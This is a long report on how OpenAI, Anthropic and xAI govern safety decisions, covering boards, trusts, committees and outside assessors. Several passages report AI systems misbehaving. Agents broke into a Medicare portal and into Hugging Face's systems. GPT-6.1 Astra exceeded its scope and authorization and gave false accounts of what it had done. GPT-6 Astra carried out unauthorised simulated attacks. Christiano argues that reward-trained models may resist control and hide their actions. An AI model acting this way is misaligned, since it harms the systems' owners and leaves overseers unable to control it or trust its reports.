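The board set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Altman was one of the first members, so he helped oversee his own management. He left that September, and Kolter became chair, with D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as the other members. OpenAI said the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

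The committee's position became a legal matter in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its operating company into a public benefit corporation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have challenged the change because they protect charitable assets. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records the terms on which the state agreed not to object. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) counts 20 concessions by OpenAI. The campaigners still thought the outcome was contrary to the charity's mission, but called it "a substantial improvement" on OpenAI's first proposal.

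Under the new arrangement, the committee belongs to the nonprofit. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, told KPBS (2025) that the deal gave it a "pretty active role", including the right to control safety procedures and halt model releases. It can order a halt even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

Delaware also dealt with the overlap between the two boards. If every member of the committee also sat on the company's board, they would be checking decisions they shared responsibility for. According to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, had to be off the company's board within a year. Kolter was the first and Christiano the second. OpenAI must also notify the attorney general before making significant changes to its governance.

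Accounts differ on who makes the final decision on a release. Сизов (2026) writes in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, that the committee does. But under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's main safety framework, an internal group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendations, and the committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the leaders' decisions as final. Both accounts can be right if the leaders normally decide and the committee steps in only when it disagrees.

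The committee's influence is hard to see. If it raises no objection, it may have examined a model and approved it, or it may not have looked closely. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask for delays, but he would not say whether it ever had, because its proceedings are confidential.

### The safety teams that closed in 2024

OpenAI had created its Superalignment team in July 2023, four months before the dismissal, to find ways to control AI systems more capable than people. It promised the team, led by Sutskever and Leike, a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days and moved the remaining members to other groups. Before joining Anthropic, Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." Fortune reported that month that the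 team had never received anything close to the promised computing power.

In October 2024 OpenAI closed a second group, the AGI Readiness team, as its leader, Miles Brundage, was leaving. The team had studied how well OpenAI and the rest of the world were prepared for human-level AI. One of its members, Rosie Campbell, testified for Musk's side in 2026. According to The Mendocino Voice, she said the team had worried about a few companies controlling too much of the world's AI. OpenAI offered members of the closed teams the chance to find other jobs there, but Campbell saw none that would let her continue this work, and she left.

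Campbell also told the court that the directors who joined after Altman's return did not have "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. That was true of Taylor and Summers. The board had lost both Toner and Sutskever, who was also running a safety team. That description was less accurate once Kolter joined in August 2024, before OpenAI closed Campbell's team.

The closures fit the prediction that a board without safety specialists will give safety less protection, but it isn't clear that the directors had much to do with the closures. Public accounts describe decisions by managers and mention no board vote. The directors created the Safety and Security Committee eleven days after news of the Superalignment closure, so they had at least noticed the concern about safety. Campbell had also watched OpenAI move from research towards commercial products over several years, partly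 under the old board.

Other labs give no clear baseline for the comparison. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 without any change in who controlled the company, but Anthropic hired Leike to work on much the same problems in the month OpenAI dissolved his team.

### A pause in training before Christiano arrived

OpenAI became more cautious in the summer of 2026, after its models caused trouble. In June, one of its agents got into an Australian government portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. In July, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

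OpenAI described its response on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and learns to do whatever earns the most reward. OpenAI had also put its largest planned training run on hold while it tested smaller ones.

OpenAI now required automated monitoring of any reinforcement learning with tools once a model reached a certain level of capability. If the monitor found a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it would page the safety, security and research teams, who would have to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored, a large share for a company that is always short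 of chips. The announcement was written on behalf of the whole company and does not mention the board or its committee.

GPT-6 Astra prompted much of this concern. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, gave the model the company's highest rating for cybersecurity danger, "Critical", which no earlier OpenAI model had received. The rating meant that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model two days later with extra safeguards.

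### Christiano's reasons for joining

Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and its Safety and Security Committee on 9 September. He had been one of Anthropic's first trustees. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI新董事严厉警告* (2026), his last government post was head of safety at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to bring the risk of losing control down to an acceptable level. He said he was joining because he thought OpenAI could reduce that risk significantly "if OpenAI rises to the occasion". He added that his decision was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices in particular.

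He gave two reasons for thinking the danger was close. The first was that AI might soon do all the work of AI research. OpenAI had predicted that it might have AI capable of this within 18 months, while Christiano thought it could take anywhere from several months to several years. The AI systems doing the research would then build better ones. Within six months, this loop might produce more progress in algorithms than the field had made since 2017, when researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

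His second reason was reinforcement learning. A system that learns to maximize reward might also learn to resist human control, gather resources and hide what it has done, if those things help it get reward. Christiano thought recent incidents had made this more than a theoretical possibility.

Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. A constant 4% a year would give about 11.5% over three years (1 − 0.96³), so his estimate implies that he expects the risk to rise, to about 6% in each of the second and third years. He cautioned that the numbers are his personal beliefs and do not come from a model, so a difference of a point or two means little.

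Christiano also wanted companies to improve their safeguards, share evidence about risks, work towards common standards and slow down when necessary. He said he was encouraged by how seriously the committee's other members took the problem. Christiano had good reason to be polite as a new colleague, but his comment suggests that a board without safety specialists could still have had directors who cared about losing control of AI.

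### The model OpenAI didn't release

Nineteen days later, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was meant to power ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex and to handle harder tasks with less human help. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it was less lazy than its predecessor but "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". It also fell short in how it reported its work to users. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, adds that the model was more deceptive than the previous version and sometimes gave a false account of what it had done.

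The decision was expensive. According to Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, OpenAI was about to hold its yearly developer conference, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic's models. But OpenAI kept the underlying model and planned to build later versions on it. It released one of these, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so it lost several weeks rather than the whole investment.

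Jain is a manager, and Stanciuc mentions neither a director nor a vote. Jain had been in charge of safety systems for less than three months. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) reports that her predecessor, Johannes Heidecke, left in July as OpenAI merged its safety and research teams. Jain became interim head and reported to Mia Glaese, the vice president for research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that the merger would give safety staff an earlier and more direct role in launch decisions. The merger could also have made objecting harder for them, because their boss was now responsible for research too. The GPT-6.1 Astra decision suggests that they could still stop a model, or at least persuade someone more senior to stop it.

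### Resignations and outside assessors

Some of OpenAI's safety staff were not reassured. *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (Digital Market Reports, 2026) reports that David Robinson, who had led the writing of the company's safety reports, had resigned by early October and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when it needed to. This reply is consistent with the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, but it doesn't address the complaint about culture, because a company can make one careful decision and still discourage its staff from raising problems. That autumn, OpenAI also fired three employees who worked on safety.

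One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside groups investigating the Hugging Face attack. He and his colleagues feared that OpenAI was backing away from Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. Anthropic had made a similar pledge shortly before.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, which OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each has a different job:

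- Apollo is sending six people for four months to check whether models try to undermine the controls on them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- Goodfire is studying what happens inside the models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far.
- Transluce has six weeks to judge how well OpenAI's tests detect deception and similar behaviour, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains.

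Apollo's terms are better than those OpenAI offered a year earlier. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI said it reviewed and approved what outside testers published. Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), let OpenAI remove confidential information but not findings it merely dislikes. Apollo can also explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. However, it can't publish what it learns from an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

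Critics said the programme was much narrower than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Korbak called the promise "an awkward overpromise". According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the company replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the organisations over time.

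Goodfire's independence is also open to question. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal suggests some independence, but Goodfire is not an ideal judge of a lab that reportedly tried to buy it and now pays it for research.

Altman made the original promise in public as chief executive. He is also a director, but that doesn't make the promise a board decision. Competition with Anthropic explains the timing better than any change of directors. Mowshowitz notes that nobody was forcing OpenAI to let the assessors in, although the company linked the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord.

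### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI gave up a planned release for safety reasons while most of its directors came from business. This counts against the idea that a company will make such a sacrifice only if safety specialists run its board. But the executives on the board may have just let Jain and her superiors decide, so it doesn't show that they would have ordered the decision themselves. Christiano's arrival probably didn't cause the decision, because OpenAI had started slowing its training before he joined and he had been a director for less than three weeks.

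Public pressure was strong. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had resigned the day before Christiano's appointment in protest at what he considered irresponsible AI development, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026). OpenAI was already under scrutiny for the break-ins, and Altman had joined other industry leaders in calling for slower development. Another incident, caused by a model that OpenAI knew had failed its tests, would have been very hard to defend.

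Yet the company had released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, after the break-ins and with almost the same board. According to Jackson, Britain's AI Security Institute reported on 28 September that this model had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Pressure on OpenAI grew during September, which could explain why it treated the next model differently. A simpler explanation is that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse on OpenAI's own tests for deception.

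The law made the decision easier but did not clearly require it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European rules, commits the company not to release a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. California can penalise OpenAI for breaking that promise. But the rules concern severe harm, such as an incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and the framework calls most of its thresholds for loss of control "exploratory". Jain referred to the company's own standard rather than a legal limit.

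Not For Private Gain emphasises a rule that may matter more, under which directors can consider only the mission in safety decisions. A director could not lawfully have cited the cost of shelving the model as a reason to overrule Jain. If directors obey this rule, their business backgrounds should affect safety decisions less than they would at an ordinary company, though a director can still be too optimistic about a model's risks.

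A planned share listing could make OpenAI more cautious or less. Investors might avoid a company whose products break into other people's computers. But Jackson points to signs that investors were also reacting badly to talk of safety problems, and every delay gives customers a reason to try a competitor. He rejects the suspicion that OpenAI shelved the model to make its technology look more impressive, partly because many people who work on AI sincerely believe it is dangerous.

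Part of the explanation may be commercial. An agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did is a bad product for a business that wants to give it access to company accounts, so managers with no interest in catastrophic risk might also have held it back. A clearer test would be a model that customers like and only the safety staff want to stop.

Jackson's larger objection is that no private company should make this choice alone, since a competitor with the same test results might release its model. OpenAI's nonprofit committee is supposed to be a check on the company, but Kolter had not commented publicly on the break-ins by the time Christiano joined. Christiano asked people to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". So far, outsiders can verify that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, but not whether its directors took part in the decision.

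## Anthropic's trust, board and broken or kept commitments

When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. Time reported in May 2024 that Israel told them it could not. Outsiders would choose some of Anthropic's directors, but those directors would still owe duties to shareholders, so they probably couldn't act as drastically as OpenAI's had. That answer calmed investors, but it is also the main reason to doubt the arrangement, because it may matter little who picks the directors if they face the usual incentives.

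### The trust's share

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, by its own account to make directors balance profit against the public benefit at "key junctures", when the company's decisions would have consequences far beyond its own business. The trust's special shares, since replaced by a single share, could at first elect one of five directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that this number would rise to two and then three as time passed or Anthropic raised enough money. Anthropic raised the money quickly, so the trust was due to gain the right to elect a majority in November 2024. The board has since grown to seven seats. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the trust has had the right to elect four of them since February 2026, though one of the four needs an additional approval.

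The trustees can also remove the directors they elect, but they have no vote on other shareholder business and no direct power to delay a model. They advise the company and must receive advance notice of certain actions, which gives them time to object through their directors. Two examples that loops cites from the charter are handing over a sufficiently capable model and transferring most of the company's shares. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* report, describes the trust as able to block important decisions. On loops's reading of the charter, the trust could do so only through the board, although its own agreement, which was still secret then, may have given it more powers.

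The share listing made some of the trust's rules public. Anthropic had previously said that trustees choose new trustees "in consultation with Anthropic". According to Zinner, the final prospectus specifies a majority vote of the existing trustees, with advance notice to the board's Nominating and Governance Committee. Trustees serve one-year terms and can renew them without limit.

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally expects such committees to be independent of management, but it exempts a "controlled company", and KSL notes that Anthropic qualifies because the trust controls the board. The trust's control has therefore allowed Amodei, a founder, to hear about future trustees in advance. This doesn't let her veto candidates, but it gives trustees who want good relations with the company a reason to avoid those she dislikes.

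Anthropic has always kept a way to overrule the trust. In the 2023 design, a large enough majority of shareholders could rewrite the trust's rules without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a failsafe against unexpected flaws in the structure, and Israel told Time that Amazon and Google could not use it because their shares carried no vote. By September 2026, the charter barred anyone from converting the trust's share into an ordinary one without the trustees' agreement, so loops concluded that any override must be in the unpublished trust agreement.

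Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives employees other than the founders a class of share that votes "only on certain limited matters". This fits Mowshowitz's reading that employees and founders together can overrule the trust. If he is right, Anthropic's employees would not have to threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did. They would also have a financial interest in the result, since many own shares.

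### The trustees from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's executives picked the first five trustees for their expertise in AI safety, national security and social enterprise. The table lists everyone who has served.

| Trustee | Served | Main earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | 2023 | Policy or security official (RAND, a policy institute) |
| Paul Christiano | 2023 to 2024 | Safety specialist; machine-learning researcher |
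| Kanika Bahl | From 2023; left by October 2026 | Corporate executive (the charity Evidence Action) |
| Zach Robinson | From 2023; left by October 2026 | Corporate executive (an effective altruist organisation) |
| Neil Buddy Shah | From 2023; now chair | Corporate executive (the Clinton Health Access Initiative) |
| Richard Fontaine | From June 2025 | Policy official (the Center for a New American Security) |
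| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | January to August 2026 | Policy official (the Carnegie Endowment); other (judge) |
| Ben Bernanke | From July 2026 | Social scientist (economist); policy official |
| Christopher Stubbs | From October 2026 | Other (physicist) |

Christiano was the only safety specialist among the nine. Matheny had written about human extinction before his government career, so a broader definition would include him. Both left early, Matheny in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's work on AI policy, and Christiano the following April to lead AI safety work for the US government.

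The later trustees know more about institutions than about AI. Fontaine once advised Senator John McCain on foreign policy. Bernanke ran the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014. When Anthropic (2026) announced his appointment, Daniela Amodei said he would help the company anticipate AI's effects on workers and economies. Unlike safety specialists, he has dealt with a real system-wide failure, the 2008 financial crisis, though the Federal Reserve failed to foresee it.

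Stubbs helped discover that the universe's expansion is accelerating, and he belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on defence. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that his recent writing on AI is about whether scientists can reproduce results they obtained with its help. In its November filing, Anthropic still listed AI safety first among the trustees' intended areas of expertise, although none of the four trustees then serving had worked mainly in that field.

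Cuéllar's departure raises a question about trustees' independence. A former justice of the California Supreme Court, he joined the trust in January 2026 and left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Trustees own no shares, so that they don't gain from the company's growth, but a trustee who might later want a well-paid job there still has a financial reason to stay on good terms with its managers. There is no evidence that this affected anything Cuéllar did in his seven months as a trustee.

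### The directors they chose

The next table covers the directors since the trust began. loops worked out by elimination that the trust chose Liddell.

| Director | Served | Elected by | Main earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | From 2021 | Shareholders | Machine-learning researcher; safety specialist |
| Daniela Amodei | From 2021 | Shareholders | Corporate executive |
| Luke Muehlhauser | Until May 2024 | Shareholders | Safety specialist |
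| Yasmin Razavi | From 2023 | Shareholders | Investor (Spark Capital) |
| Jay Kreps | May 2024 to May 2026 | Trust | Engineer; entrepreneur (the data company Confluent) |
| Reed Hastings | From May 2025 | Trust | Entrepreneur (Netflix) |
| Chris Liddell | From February 2026 | Trust | Corporate executive; policy official |
| Vas Narasimhan | From April 2026 | Trust | Corporate executive (Novartis); other (physician) |

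Muehlhauser had run the Singularity Institute, the nonprofit that Thiel once supported, and then worked on AI policy at Open Philanthropy. He and Dario Amodei were two of the four board members in September 2023. The trust chose neither of them, and the four directors it has chosen all came from business.

The trustees were slow to use their power. They chose their first director, Kreps, in May 2024. They were due to gain a third seat that November but did not add Hastings until the following May. By loops's count of who elected whom, their appointees first outnumbered the other directors in April 2026, when Narasimhan joined. That majority ended little more than a month later, when Kreps resigned in May, presumably because of a conflict of interest. His seat was still empty in early October, when Dario Amodei could break ties.

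In October 2026 Narasimhan and Liddell were the members of the board's safety and risk committee, according to KSL, and Hastings was the lead independent director. Narasimhan's career is relevant because he ran drug development at Novartis before becoming its chief executive, and drug companies must prove that a product is safe enough before they can sell it. Still, neither committee member had worked mainly on the risks of AI. OpenAI's safety committee included Christiano and Kolter, who studies how AI systems fail, although OpenAI had no safety specialists among its founders. Judging by the two companies' founding teams, one would have expected Anthropic's committee to have more expertise in AI safety than OpenAI's, but by 2026 the opposite was true.

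### Fewer specialists, more power

Safety specialists became rarer as the trust gained power. In September 2023, when the trust could elect one director, three of the nine trustees and directors were safety specialists. In October 2026, when it could elect four, Dario Amodei was the only safety specialist among the ten trustees and directors.

The trust's growing power probably didn't cause the departures, because Matheny, Christiano and Muehlhauser had all gone by the end of May 2024, before the trust could fill two board seats. Since Christiano left, the trustees have made eight appointments, four to the trust and four to the board, and none went to a safety specialist. This pattern is more suggestive than the departures, but it could be luck. If each appointment had a one-in-five chance of going to a safety specialist, the proportion among the first trustees, all eight would go to other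 people about 17% of the time (0.8⁸).

Requiring independence may also make it harder to appoint specialists. Many people who study the risks of advanced AI work for a lab, hold shares in one, or receive grants from donors who do. Others want jobs in government, as Christiano did. An economist in his seventies or a Harvard physicist has fewer such ties. A company preparing to sell shares also had reasons to want people whom investors and officials would recognise.

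Mowshowitz objects that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. Whether that is a weakness depends on the trustees' role. They don't test models, and Chile's hospital reform suggests that management training can matter more than knowing the subject. But a trust without specialists must rely on the company's staff or outside advisers to notice when a technical report leaves out an important test.

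### The founders' 50.1%

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and Anthropic (2026) announced the next day that it had completed the sale of 1.127 billion shares. The founders' special share took effect with the listing. It carries 50.1% of the general vote, which decides shareholder proposals and elects the three directors the trust doesn't choose, so the founders can win both kinds of vote without support from public shareholders.

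The seven founders control the special share's votes only if a majority of them agree. Otherwise, according to Lichtenberg, the share follows the public vote. If four founders support a proposal and every other shareholder opposes it, the proposal passes with 50.1% of the vote. If the founders are deadlocked and the public votes 60 to 40 against, the special share also splits 60 to 40 against and the proposal fails.

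In this design, the founders' voting control does not depend on their wealth. By Lichtenberg's figures, each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, so together they own roughly 10% of the company. They have pledged to give away 80% of that, which would leave them with about 2% of the company and the same control. Doing so might make them less concerned with the share price, but no one with a larger stake could hold them to account. After the listing, Amazon owned 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, but neither could vote on general matters.

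The founders' share ends when fewer than three of the seven have belonged to their voting company for 90 days, which could take decades. Dina reports that the founders can name successors in a confidential, ranked list. Once the share ends, directors will serve three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election each year. Staggered elections make a hostile takeover slower, and the end of the founders' share would leave the trust as the most powerful single shareholder.

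Until then, the trust and the founders depend on each other. The trust's four directors can outvote the three elected by the founders, but only if the trustees fill every seat and their directors vote together. The founders also run the company day to day and control what directors hear about it. OpenAI's former directors complained about the same control over information, and the trust's right to elect directors does not remove it.

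### The promise to pause

Anthropic's best-known safety promise was in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. The policy sorted models into levels of danger and required safeguards for each level. The original wording, quoted in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, was that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if models became more capable before the safeguards were ready. The same newsletter essay cites a critic who says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast", as Ulysses was bound so that he could hear the sirens safely.

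Anthropic could amend the policy from the start, and the 2024 version also allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor had already built an equally dangerous model without such safeguards.

In February 2026 Anthropic revised its safety policy and removed the promise to pause development unilaterally. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It replaces the old requirement with a nonbinding public roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of Anthropic's models. Outsiders review some of these reports. Anthropic would still consider delaying a model if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

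Kaplan, the co-founder then in charge of the policy, told Time that stopping alone would help nobody while competitors continued. Anthropic also argued that tests had not shown when a model becomes dangerous as clearly as it had expected, that governments had done little, and that no single company could meet the strictest security standards without government help.

These reasons are serious, but Anthropic could have foreseen competitors and uncertain tests in 2023, and the point of the promise was to resist pressure to keep up. A company that pauses only when it is ahead will also find it easy to believe that it is behind. However, a pause by one lab might hand the lead to a less careful one, and the regular reports give outsiders information that the old policy did not. Anthropic changed the policy by its own procedure and is not known to have trained a model that the old rule forbade,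 but it withdrew the commitment before it required any sacrifice, so it can't be credited with keeping it.

Under the 2024 rules, the board had to approve changes after consulting the trust. The trustees' advice is not public, and none of them is known to have objected. By then, none of them was a safety specialist. But two of the founders with the strongest safety backgrounds, Dario Amodei and Olah, still worked at the company, and Amodei was its chief executive and a director. Having safety specialists in charge therefore did not protect this promise. Their beliefs may even have worked against it, since the argument in *Core views* that safety researchers must study the most capable models is also an argument against stopping.

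### The dispute with the Pentagon

That same week, Anthropic refused to give up a different commitment. In July 2025 it had signed a contract worth up to $200 million with the US defence department. The contract ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without a human. The department wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose and gave the company until 27 February 2026 to agree.

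Dario Amodei refused the day before the deadline. He argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, though he did not object to military work in general. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said he would label the company a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its business with military contractors. OpenAI announced an agreement with the defence department within hours.

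Anthropic sued on 9 March. Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March, but on 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate order against the company. Neither ruling settled whether the government had acted lawfully. Tensions with the Pentagon were continuing on 1 June, when Anthropic announced that it had confidentially filed for a share sale, according to the CNBC report in Slashdot's *Anthropic Files to Go Public*.

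The refusal is the strongest evidence that Anthropic's leaders will make sacrifices for a principle. The company told the court that the government's measures could cost it billions in revenue. It also gained from the dispute, as Claude rose to the top of Apple's American app chart within days. But Amodei could not have counted on that when he refused. Google's leaders faced a similar choice in April and accepted the wider terms.

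The same people made both decisions in one week, so their occupations can't explain why Anthropic kept its limits on military use but dropped its commitment to pause. Keeping the limits lost Anthropic one customer's business but left it free to build better models, while a pause would have stopped the work on which all its revenue depends. Dropping the limits would also have been a visible and embarrassing concession to an outside opponent, whereas nobody outside the company was demanding that it abandon the pause.

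There is no public sign that the trust took part in the defence dispute, although Fontaine's expertise was directly relevant. Liddell, a former Trump official, had joined the board that month, but his appointment did not prevent a break with the administration.

### Coxon's resignation and the November statement

Criticism grew in the months before the listing. Jacob Coxon, who resigned on 8 September, warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). A better trust would not have addressed his complaint, which was about the race itself.

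Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, though he judged current models to be low-risk. The two men apparently disagreed less about the danger than about whether working at a leading lab reduces it.

On 18 November, the day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers argued that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the abandoned promise to pause. The Next Web reported that supporters ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster (*Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, 2026). They included Max Tegmark, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. By 24 November the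 organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

Tegmark's institute had given Anthropic the best grade in its safety index that summer, but that grade was a C+, so the two judgments are compatible. The organisers had a possible conflict of interest, since xAI had named the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, as an adviser at xAI's launch. That tie can't explain why such a varied group signed, though people who want slower AI and those who want it faster may have signed for opposite reasons.

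Anthropic's share-sale documents support part of the charge. According to Mowshowitz's summary, the business plan depends on AI that helps to build its successors, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. He also thinks the filing plays down the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. Lawyers write a share prospectus to prevent lawsuits, so it is weak evidence of a company's values. But it would be odd for Anthropic to mislead investors about how it plans to make money.

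According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic is willing to admit outside evaluators even if other companies don't, but will slow its development only if the rest of the industry does too. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* lists legal backing for safety as one of five goals by which the company measures itself. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei writes that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith".

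Anthropic promises to publish this report every year, which is more than Delaware law requires. The report ends with a two-page commentary by the trust, after the company's own assessment. The outside experts at Google had their most lasting effect when they could publish, so the commentary may prove more useful to the trustees than some of their formal rights. That will depend on whether they ever use it to disagree with the company.

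Investors showed little concern. On 17 November Anthropic expected to sell its shares for $70 to $78 each. The next day, the date of the statement, it set the price at $83. Two days later the shares closed at $88.91, according to Zinner.

### What governance scholars expect

Legal scholars disagree about whether the trust is too weak or too strong. Noah Feldman, a Harvard law professor who advised Anthropic on its early governance, told Time in 2024 that nothing exactly like the trust had been tried and that even the best designs sometimes fail. Israel, the general counsel, described the duty of a public benefit corporation as "a flexibility, not a mandate".

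Stavros Gadinis of Berkeley's law school sees value in the flexibility that a public benefit corporation gives its directors. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), he gives the example of Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much more than the company was worth that its directors had to accept, even if they thought he would be a bad owner for a public forum. The MPower ruling confirmed that directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom.

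Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, thinks the real test will come when serving the public benefit hurts business. Competition from Chinese models with fewer restrictions might lead American labs to loosen their own. She also worries that people in Silicon Valley sincerely believe whatever they are building is good for humanity. Board members can share that belief regardless of their professional backgrounds, and no trustee from outside the industry has yet had to challenge it in public.

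Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, has the opposite worry, that guardians may do harm and be impossible to remove. His example is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose independent board kept control of its social mission after Unilever bought the company. Seven American states divested almost $1 billion of pension holdings after one of the board's political decisions. Fried told Fortune (2026) that the board's members could do whatever they wanted, however much it damaged Unilever. Anthropic's founders seem to have taken this risk seriously, because they left themselves and their employees a way to overrule the trust. This protects the company if the trust is reckless, but could also take away a careful trust's power when it most needed to use it.

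## Labs led without safety specialists

xAI, Meta and DeepSeek each have a founder with enough votes to overrule everyone else, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic. None of the three had a safety specialist among its founders, and neither did Character.AI, a chatbot company that two prominent Google researchers started in 2021. When such a company's product hurts people, its leaders may have lacked the expertise to foresee the harm, or someone in the company may have foreseen it but had no way to stop the person in charge.

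### xAI's board of one

xAI began in March 2023 with Musk as its only director and his personal money manager as its secretary, according to Fan and Nguyen. None of his 11 co-founders had a seat on the board. In the same month Musk signed an open letter asking every lab to pause training of the most powerful models for six months.

Before Dan Hendrycks became xAI's outside safety adviser, his newsletter warned that a new Musk lab would intensify competition and leave less time for safety. Hendrycks then emailed xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin to ask about the company's safety plans, which led to the job, according to TIME. He said that Musk agreed with him that "we should not try to win the extinction race". Hendrycks took a salary of $1 a year and no shares, which kept him free of financial conflicts but gave him no vote.

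xAI was originally a Nevada benefit corporation. The Decoder explained that this form required it to publish a yearly report on its public impact, with an outsider's assessment. According to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which summarises a CNBC investigation, xAI never delivered the reports and then gave up the status. It had done so by May 2024, but a year later Musk's own lawyer was still calling it a public benefit corporation, as were Fan and Nguyen. Musk was meanwhile suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. The change probably made little practical difference, because the duty to balance profit against the public good had rested on one director, who was also the founder.

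xAI bought X, Musk's social network, in March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. It has since renamed the lab SpaceX Super Intelligence. Musk controlled the companies on both sides of each deal. The second deal put xAI under a nine-member board, but Musk can elect all of its members, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Only holders of a special class of shares can remove him, and he owns most of those shares. Three public pension officials objected that this made him "unfireable without his own consent" (Levine, DiNapoli and Frost, in *Letter to SpaceX re*).

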